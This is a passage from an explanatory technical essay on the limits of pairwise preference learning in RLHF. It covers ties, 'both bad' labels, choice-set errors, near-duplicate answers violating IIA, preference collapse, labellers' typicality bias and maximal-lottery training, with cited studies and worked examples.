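In the first case, the policy becomes more confidently wrong and gives the correct answer less often. Subtracting 5 from all three scores would not help, because Canberra needs a higher score than the false answers, and comparing two false answers can't give it one. Labellers who knew that both answers were false might prefer the tentative one, which would do less harm. But if the reward model then gave both tentative answers one point more than Sydney, the policy would still answer Melbourne 63% of the time.

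### The case for more varied comparisons

Some researchers would keep ordinary comparisons and collect more of them, among more varied answers. If labellers choose Canberra over Melbourne 95% of the time, Canberra scores three points more than Melbourne. Sydney scores one point more than Melbourne, so Canberra scores two points more than Sydney, even if nobody compared the two. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) support this view in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They prove that, given enough data, the usual training method recovers the right probabilities for the kinds of pairs compared if people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model is flexible enough.

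Researchers found that two properties determine how much data is enough. One is the margin, the difference between two answers' scores. A small error is less likely to reverse a large margin. The other is connectivity, or how well the compared pairs constrain the scores of the answers the developer cares about. Connectivity is low if two reward models can agree on nearly all the compared pairs and still score those answers very differently.

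To test this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions and responses. Two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity to the test data and gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. A third dataset had smaller margins but much higher connectivity, and gave 78.4%. Pairs from UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2%. The results support using relevant, varied comparisons. But the test measures only how often the model picks the better answer, so a reward model could score 100% without being able to tell whether either answer was acceptable.

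Sampling fresh answers during training strengthens this case, because labellers then see what the current policy writes. If the policy gives the correct answer 10% of the time, there is about a 99% chance that 20 pairs of fresh answers will include it at least once. As training makes the correct answer more common, later comparisons will include it more often. But if the policy gives the correct answer only once in a thousand attempts, the chance is about 4%. More sampling therefore works well when the policy sometimes succeeds, as long as the answers aren't near-duplicates and the labellers can recognise the correct one.

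Some preferences also can't be revealed by any number of these comparisons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives an example in which someone wants two people, say Ann and Ben, to get one good each. Asked who should get the first good, this person can't answer without knowing who will get the second. If Ann will get the second, Ben should get the first, and if Ben will get the second, Ann should get the first. The two cases cancel exactly, so the comparison doesn't reveal the wish to share. Someone who wants an AI system to vary the political parties it uses as examples has a similar preference, because no single response can satisfy or violate it.

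### Ties and the bias from forcing a choice

Another approach is to give labellers more possible answers, starting with a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model to language models. It has an extra parameter θ, which is at least 1 and rises with people's tendency to declare ties:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(A=B)=\frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(\theta e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})}$$

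When θ is 1, ties are impossible and the formula reduces to the ordinary model. If labellers would have declared a tie but have to choose, Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that they pick at random. Half of the ties then count as wins for each answer, and a reward model that ignores ties learns a difference of

$$\Delta\hat r=\Delta r+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta r}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta r}}$$

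where Δ*r* is the true difference, *r*_A − *r*_B. The table shows the effect when θ is 2.

| True difference | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | Difference learned from forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 27% | 16% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 79% | 15% | 6% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 2.80 |

Forced choices make the difference look smaller but never reverse it. The understatement is at most 0.22 points when θ is 2, but can reach 0.96 when θ is 5. This result depends on labellers breaking ties at random. If they break ties by choosing the more confident answer, the reward model learns to score confident answers higher.

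When Liu, Ge and Zhu corrected for this bias while training a small model on an existing set of comparisons, its accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. They had no human-labelled ties, so they also asked two language models whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labelled 847 as ties and the other 3,553, so the number of ties evidently depends heavily on the labeller.

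Ties are common when people can declare them. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) counted ties in 29.4% of a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored each response, 17.0% of pairs had equal scores. Their method, also called TODO, modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. If a pair has a clear winner, TODO requires the difference in implied scores to exceed a margin α. If the pair is tied, it moves the scores closer together.

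It is unclear how much the ties themselves help. On the Arena data, adding ties raised TODO's accuracy at predicting clear preferences by 1.7 points when α was 0.1, but by only 0.3 points when α was 0.5. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, TODO's largest lead over DPO, 4.8 points, came from a Mistral model trained without ties, so much of the method's advantage probably comes from the margin.

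A tie also can't show that both answers are bad. In the formula above, adding a constant to both scores leaves the probability of a tie unchanged. A pair of excellent answers can therefore get the same label as a pair of false ones. If TODO's policy already gives two tied answers equal scores, the pair causes no update, even if both answers are false. This is still better than DPO, which would make one of them more likely.

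### Labels for bad answers

A "both bad" label adds something that a tie lacks, because it compares each answer with a standard. In a simple model of this, a labeller accepts an answer with score *r* with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*r*)), so an answer with a score of 0 is acceptable half the time. If the labeller judges each answer separately, the probability of rejecting both is

$$P(\text{both bad})=\frac{1}{1+e^{r_A}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{r_B}}$$

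The probability that a labeller marks neither answer as good is about 13% when answers A and B score 1 and 0, and about 98% when they score −4 and −5. The probability of preferring A is 73% in both cases, so only the "neither is good" label can distinguish them. In practice, labellers will differ in what they consider acceptable, and the model would need to allow for that.

The policy's training must then use this information. If a GRPO group contains four answers that score −4 and four that score −5, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so training still reinforces the less bad answers. Adding one "I don't know" response with a score of 0 would raise the group's average to −4. The −4 answers would then have an advantage of 0 and the −5 answers an advantage of −1, so training would reinforce only "I don't know". A developer could instead leave out groups where every answer falls below the standard,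 but the policy would then learn nothing from those prompts.

Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for a tie and for "both are bad", but a method with a single category for ties can't use the distinction. Liu, Ge and Zhu used language models to judge their trained policies, and let these judges answer "Neither" or "Both" when asked which response was more helpful. They calculated win rates only from the clear wins and losses, which left out these answers.

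Absolute ratings record how good each answer is. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 scores answers on qualities including helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. But if a developer converts the ratings into preferences, a pair rated 2 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 9 and 8. Keeping the ratings preserves this difference, but it requires labellers to use the scale consistently. Pukdee and colleagues point out that people usually find it much easier to state a preference than to give a calibrated score.

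Single good-or-bad labels are simpler than a scale. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a 2024 method, uses them to train a policy on individual responses. It makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely than they were under the starting model, so it can lower the probability of both Sydney and Melbourne. But the labels don't specify which answer should become more likely instead, so the policy may answer Perth. Each answer also has to be judged on its own. If a developer instead marks the winner of every comparison as good and the loser as bad, Sydney will be labelled good.

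Guo, Yin and colleagues compared KTO with pairwise methods on Mistral-7B. Trained on UltraFeedback without ties, KTO predicted 73.8% of preferences correctly, compared with 76.4% for DPO and 77.2% for TODO. On a conversation test, KTO scored 5.63, DPO 5.94 and TODO 5.85. These tests favour pairwise methods or measure general quality. They don't test whether a policy has learned to avoid the available answers when all of them are bad, which is where KTO should have an advantage.

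### Indifference and inner conflict

Labellers who can declare a tie may do so for very different reasons. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, where there is little reason to favour either option, from inner conflict, where there are strong reasons to favour each. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich is indifferent, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers is probably conflicted.

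In their model, a person has several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family, with weights that add up to 1. The model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately, giving *s*⁺ for the first option and *s*⁻ for the second. It then calculates

$$v=s^+ + s^-,\qquad d=s^+ - s^-$$

If the total *v* is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If it is above the threshold but the difference *d* is small relative to *v*, the person is conflicted. For example, the totals might both be 0.02 for the bag and the sandwich, and both be 0.45 for the mother and the strangers. The difference is zero in each case, so the Bradley–Terry model makes the same prediction for both dilemmas, a 50% chance of either choice.

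Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose. Each decision involved five candidates with five characteristics, and the learner had to infer how much weight a person gave each characteristic. The learner assumed the Bradley–Terry model, but the simulated people resolved their indecision in other ways. In the table, "average loss" is the share of the available benefit that the learned rule lost on a typical decision, and "worst loss" is the share it lost in its worst mistake.

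| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important priority that favoured one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| The candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forcing a choice therefore did little harm on average but could cause serious errors in particular cases. Letting people report that they were undecided also made learning much faster. At moderate levels of indecision, the learner's average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%, compared with 1.2% for forced choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Discarding the undecided answers gave a loss of 1.8%. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the reasons on each side are nearly balanced, or that neither side has much in its favour.

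Separating indifference from conflict hardly affected the speed of learning, so a single "undecided" button may be enough for learning quickly. The distinction could still matter to a developer, since a conflicted person may not endorse either choice. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that their simulated people reported indecision accurately, whereas real labellers might use the button to avoid effort. The learner also chose its own questions, and the benefits could be smaller if the questions were chosen at random.

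Preference comparisons give labellers no way to report that both answers are bad. The model's evidence consists only of differences between the options, so a labeller's indifference could mean that the answers are equally false or equally good. To cover these cases, a labelling form needs one question about which answer is better, with "undecided" as an option, and another about whether each answer is acceptable.

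### When the learner is wrong about the options

A learner can infer what a person wants from their choice only if it knows what else they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

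A choice set is the set of options a person chooses from. Freedman and colleagues classify a learner's mistakes about the choice set by how the assumed set differs from the real one and by whether the best option was available to the person. They tested each class with 24 simulations in which a robot learned from routes demonstrated on a grid containing lava. They measured regret, which is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong choice set instead of the right one.

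| Class | Learner's assumed set | Best option available to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Lacks some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Includes extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Lacks some and includes others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Includes extra options | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Lacks some and includes others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did no harm. But a few B3 cases were disastrous, with regret as high as 24.7. In one example, the person had only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a set of options that left out the other poor route and included several better ones, so the chosen route was the longest and had the most lava in that set. The robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

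The same reversal can happen with text. Suppose a learner initially thinks it equally likely that labellers value truth, scoring Canberra 3, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 0, or that they value a confident tone, scoring Sydney 3 and the others 0. A labeller then chooses Sydney over Melbourne. The learner's probability that labellers value tone rises from 50% to 57% if it knows the alternative was Melbourne, but to 89% if it wrongly assumes the alternative was Canberra.

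An ordinary reward model avoids this mistake because, as Freedman and colleagues note, the choice set in a comparison is the options compared. The mistake becomes possible when a developer keeps the preferred response without the alternatives. For example, a log of responses that users accepted may omit the alternatives, and a developer who later fills them in with better answers could create a B3 error. Training a policy to imitate preferred responses carries a related risk, because it treats the better of two poor answers as ideal.

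Freedman and colleagues suggest that a learner unsure of the options should assume a large choice set, because this makes B3 errors less likely. This is sensible for a robot watching a person, but when neither answer is good, it could still produce a B2 error, in which the best option is one the learner assumed but the person didn't have. When the options are written responses, it is safer to store both responses with every preference.

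### Having labellers supply the missing answer

A labeller who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra could write the correct answer or edit one of the false ones. Unlike more sampling, this provides a good answer even if the policy almost never produces one. The reward model can then learn that the new answer is better than both original responses.

A higher score may not make the policy use the new answer. If the starting policy gives the answer a probability of 0.01% and β is 1, scoring five points higher than every other answer raises that probability to only about 1.5%. The developer would also need to train the policy to imitate the written answer, which is reasonable here because the labeller was free to write the best answer they could.

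Writing an answer takes more time and knowledge than choosing one, and labellers who don't know that Sydney is wrong can't correct it. A developer can limit the extra work by requesting a new answer only when a labeller rejects both responses. If that happens on 15% of 10,000 pairs, labellers have to write 1,500 answers.

Edited answers also raise a statistical problem. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model is appropriate if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. An edited answer depends on the response it replaces, so they warn that the model may not fit such data. They did not test edited answers, but in a simulation with preferences that broke the model's assumptions, more data did not remove the error. With about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points,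 compared with 2.8 when the assumptions held.

If labellers compare each edited answer only with its original, the reward model might learn that "Canberra" is better than "Sydney" where one replaced the other, without learning how either compares with a separately written response. Labellers can fill this gap by also comparing the edited answer with other responses to the same prompt, including "I don't know".

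## How the set of answers offered distorts the learned preference

A reward model can learn the wrong preference even when labellers have good answers to choose from. If a list contains three versions of one answer, the people who like it divide their choices among the three, as similar candidates split the vote in an election. The usual statistical model then scores each version too low.

### Dogs, cats and felines

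For a list of more than two answers, developers usually extend the Bradley–Terry model so that the probability of choosing answer *y* from a list *L* is

$$P(y\mid L)=\frac{e^{r_y}}{\sum_{y'\in L}e^{r_{y'}}}$$

The odds of choosing one answer over another depend only on the difference between their scores, whatever else is on the list. R. Duncan Luce set out this property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), in 1959. It sounds reasonable, since someone who prefers tea to coffee shouldn't switch to coffee because a café also sells juice.

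*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) gives an example where independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails. Half of a population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so people choosing between "dog" and "cat" split evenly. If "feline" is added, the dog lovers still choose "dog", while the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". The shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, and the odds of "dog" against "cat" rise from 1:1 to 2:1. A model that assumes IIA and gives all three words the same score predicts a third each, even though half the population still prefers dogs. The problem is common with text because most answers can be reworded in many ways without changing what people think of them.

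### One answer against three similar ones

Suppose a list contains one answer in style A and three nearly identical answers in style B, and 60% of people prefer B. Those people choose among the three B answers at random, so A gets 40% of the choices and each B answer gets 20%. A reward model that fits these shares gives A twice the weight of any B answer, or a score about 0.69 points higher. It then predicts that 67% of people would prefer A to a single B answer, when only 40% would.

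More generally, if a share *p* of people prefer A and the list has *m* answers in style B, each B answer gets (1 − *p*)/*m* of the choices. The learned difference in scores is

$$r_A-r_B=\log\frac{p}{(1-p)/m}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log m$$

The first term is the true difference and the second is the distortion. A gets the higher score when *p* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*m*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/(*m* + 1). With three B answers, A gets the higher score if more than a quarter of people prefer it. The table shows the effect when 40% prefer A.

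| B answers on the list | Choices for each B answer | Learned score of A minus B | Predicted preference for A in a pair | Support A needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −0.41 | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.29 | 57% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.69 | 67% | 25% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 1.79 | 86% | 10% |

In practice the policy writes the lists, so their make-up varies. Xu and colleagues consider lists of *n* answers from a policy that writes in the more popular style with probability ζ. They prove that the less popular style gets the higher score if the share of people who prefer the popular one is below

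$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^n}{1-\zeta^n-(1-\zeta)^n}$$

*F* is the average share of popular-style answers in lists that contain both styles. For pairs, *F* is always one half, so the reward model favours the style most people prefer. In one simulation, 60% of people preferred one style and the policy already wrote in that style 80% of the time. With lists of four, *F* was 66%, more than the 60% of people who preferred the style, so the reward model favoured the other one. A policy that is already good at writing what most people like makes the problem worse because it fills the lists with similar good answers.

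With enough data, the trained policy in the simulation almost always wrote in the less popular style. This extreme result depends partly on the training formula, in which the penalty for moving away from the starting policy becomes relatively weaker as the dataset grows. DPO fails under the same condition.

### Short and informative answers about Oppenheimer

Xu and colleagues also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They sampled answers to one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short denial, while GPT-4 added details such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project.

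One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other had 800 lists, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the labellers. It was instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, and it chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time in both formats.

After training on pairs, the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher, and it predicted about 70% of the choices in 1,000 new pairs. After training on lists of four, it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing.

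The result agrees with the formula, since 30% is just above the 25% threshold. The formula predicts that if 80% of the simulated labellers had preferred informative answers, the reward model would have ranked the styles correctly but with too small a difference between them. Xu and colleagues published results only for this prompt, but they report that other prompts behaved similarly. Real labellers may care about differences between the three longer answers, which would split their votes less evenly.

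### Comparing answers two at a time

Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is "not pronounced" in ordinary RLHF, which uses pairs. When a pair has one answer in each style, similar answers can't split the vote. But using only pairs gives up information, since a list of four answers contains six pairs. It also excludes some convenient data, such as records of which suggested reply a customer-service agent chose from a list.

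They suggest that converting a choice from a list into several pairwise choices might be more robust. The obvious conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, doesn't help in the four-answer case. Among 100 people, the 40 who choose A produce 120 wins for A over a B answer. The 60 who choose a B answer produce only 60 wins over A, so A still wins two-thirds of these comparisons. Having labellers rank all four answers would fix this, because the people who prefer B would place all three B answers above A. A would then win 40% of the comparisons, which matches the share of people who prefer it.

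Some training methods distort the learned preference even when answers are compared in pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to make a policy reflect the variety of people's preferences, and it bases an answer's score on the policy's own probability of giving that answer. If 60% of people prefer one style, each answer in that style becomes 1.5 times as probable as each answer in the other. With ten possible answers in each style, the policy writes in the popular style 60% of the time, as intended. With ten in the popular style and 100 in the other, it writes in the popular style only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are many more ways to phrase an idea in a thousand words than in ten.

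The preferences learned in ordinary pairwise training can also depend on which other answers labellers compare. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But everyone prefers red to green, so red wins seven of its ten comparisons, while blue wins six of its ten.

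If labellers compare all the pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by total wins, which gives the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. The reward model therefore ranks red first, although a majority prefers blue to either of the others. Removing green puts blue first. Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green is in effect an inferior copy of red that gives it easy wins. A near-duplicate can thus help an answer in pairwise training, although it takes votes from that answer in a list.

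Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. After RLHF, the model almost always answered red when there were three colours and blue when there were two. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training gives each pair a weight that depends on how often labellers compared it. In the colour example, a developer could change the winner by showing labellers red and green together less often.

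Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe these results as a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), while Xu and colleagues criticize RLHF for assuming IIA, but they use the term for different properties. Xu and colleagues mean Luce's version, which requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is on the list. Reward models satisfy this requirement, but people's real choices violate it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mean the version in Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting, which requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. RLHF violates that requirement, although many people would want it to be met.

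### From a small preference to near-certainty

Even a correctly learned preference can narrow what a model writes. Under the usual penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability π₀ by *e*^(*r*/β), so the odds between two answers are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

The table shows how often the trained policy gives answer A if it originally gave the two answers equally often.

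| People who prefer A | Score difference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 73% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A small β also magnifies errors caused by the list of answers. In the four-answer case, suppose the policy originally writes in style A a quarter of the time. The learned difference of 0.69 points doubles A's odds when β is 1 and multiplies them by 1,024 when β is 0.1. With the smaller β, the policy then writes in style A 99.7% of the time, although 60% of people prefer B. With the correct scores, it would write in style B 99.4% of the time, which suits the majority, but the other 40% would almost never get the style they prefer.

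Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for cases where a policy virtually ignores minority preferences. They point out that choosing a moderate β doesn't prevent it, because the starting policy may already be lopsided. Suppose 70% of people prefer B, but the starting policy gives A 99 times as often as B. Even if the reward scores match these preferences exactly and β is 1, the trained policy still gives A, the minority's choice, about 98% of the time.

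Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and found that the starting model often gave almost all of the pair's combined probability to one of them, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a short response can be far more probable than a long one that expresses the same opinion. The researchers suspect that length explains part of the imbalance, which is therefore weak evidence that the models had lopsided opinions.

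The remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to *e*^*r*, where *r* is the response's reward, regardless of the starting policy. Applying the method directly to OPT-1.3B, a small model, produced unnatural text, so a revised version limits the new term to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model.

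The restricted method reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's (0 is a perfect match) from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. For Llama, responses also became more than twice as long and slightly less natural by a standard measure. Variety, measured by entropy, fell from 1.05 to 0.79 even though the policy matched the reward model more closely.

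Preference matching has the same problem with synonyms. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal scores, it gives each word a third of the probability, so the policy names cats two-thirds of the time even though the population is evenly split between dogs and cats. With correct scores in the four-answer case, it would use style A only 18% of the time, although 40% of people prefer it.

### Labellers' taste for familiar text

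Labellers' own preferences may narrow a model's output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that people systematically favour familiar text, and that this "typicality bias" is a major cause of models' repetitive output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that labellers tend to prefer responses to which a model assigned higher probability before preference training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the bias, because even a reward model that fits the comparisons perfectly will reproduce it.

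A simple calculation shows how much a mild bias could matter. Suppose two answers are equally good, but labellers' scores also include α times the logarithm of each answer's starting probability. The best policy then satisfies

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If the starting probabilities are 60% and 40% and α is 0.5, labellers choose the more familiar answer only 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, training raises the policy's probability of giving that answer from 60% to 92%.

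Later tests confirm that models can be extremely repetitive, but they don't isolate the effect of preference comparisons. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts that called for an even choice among several options. More than 94% of the responses gave the same option. On some prompts the model favoured it by odds of over a million to one. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2, which makes output more random, would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. The paper traces this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions, which can include much besides preference comparisons.

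*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example responses preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, the answers to a given question all had essentially the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions. Those questions are about facts, so agreement on one answer isn't necessarily a fault. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites Karouzos and colleagues, who found that some families of models lost the most variety while learning from examples, before any preference training. The paper also reports that some models are more varied than the human text they should resemble. Typicality bias is therefore a plausible contributor to the loss of variety, but it can't explain every case.

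*Verbalized Sampling* proposes prompting the model to write out a probability distribution over responses instead of giving a single response. This remedy needs no further training and may recover variety that the model still has, but it doesn't change the reward model's preferences.

### Removing copies or modelling them

A developer who wants to keep using lists can remove near-duplicates before labellers see them. In the four-answer case, this leaves one answer in each style and restores the 40–60 split. Deciding what counts as a duplicate is difficult, though. GPT-4's three answers about Oppenheimer might differ in wording and detail, so a filter that matches text could miss them. A looser filter might treat two recommendations for the same drug as duplicates even when one gives ten times the dose of the other. Removing one would also remove the comparison that trains the reward model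 to take the dose into account.

Another approach is to keep every answer and use a choice model that accounts for similarity between answers. Xu and colleagues describe models in which people fall into several types, each with its own scores. Suppose 40% of people score A five points above B, and the other 60% score B five points above A. The model predicts that 40% will choose A when it is paired with one B answer and 39% will choose it when it is listed with three, so it can learn nearly the same preference from either format.

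However, the developer must infer the types from data, which is hard if each labeller makes only a few choices. The developer must also decide how much weight to give each type, because there is no longer a single score to train the policy on. Xu and colleagues use these models to explain the failure and leave designing a better training method to future work.

### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a voting rule called a maximal lottery. A lottery here is a probability distribution over answers. For each pair of answers, the rule uses the margin, which is the number of people who prefer *a* to *b* minus the number who prefer *b* to *a*. If *M* contains these margins, a lottery π is maximal when

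$$\pi^{T}M\pi'\ge 0\quad\text{for every other lottery }\pi'$$

This means no other lottery has a majority over it on average. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, it gets all the probability, so blue wins the colour example with or without green. Adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the outcome, provided everyone ranks the two side by side. If majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red by equal margins, each colour gets a third of the probability.

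To train a policy this way, the developer samples several answers and rewards each according to how often people would prefer it to the others. The reward changes as the policy changes, so the policy in effect competes against itself. In the tests with Gemma 2 2B, the policy trained this way almost always answered blue in both versions of the colour example. With the circular preferences, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the policy trained with ordinary RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

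A maximal lottery protects the majority's preference from irrelevant alternatives, but it doesn't protect the minority's. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, that answer gets a probability of 100%, whereas preference matching would give it 51%. The rule also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, and because it uses only the margins between answers, it can't show when every answer is bad.

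The experiments were also much simpler than ordinary text generation. The model chose among only three one-word answers, and the training program looked up the share of simulated people who preferred each one. For the maximal-lottery method, a tenth of every training batch was an even sample of the three colours, so that all three answers stayed in the training data. A policy that writes whole paragraphs would need a learned model of people's preferences between pairs, and the policy could exploit any errors in that model.
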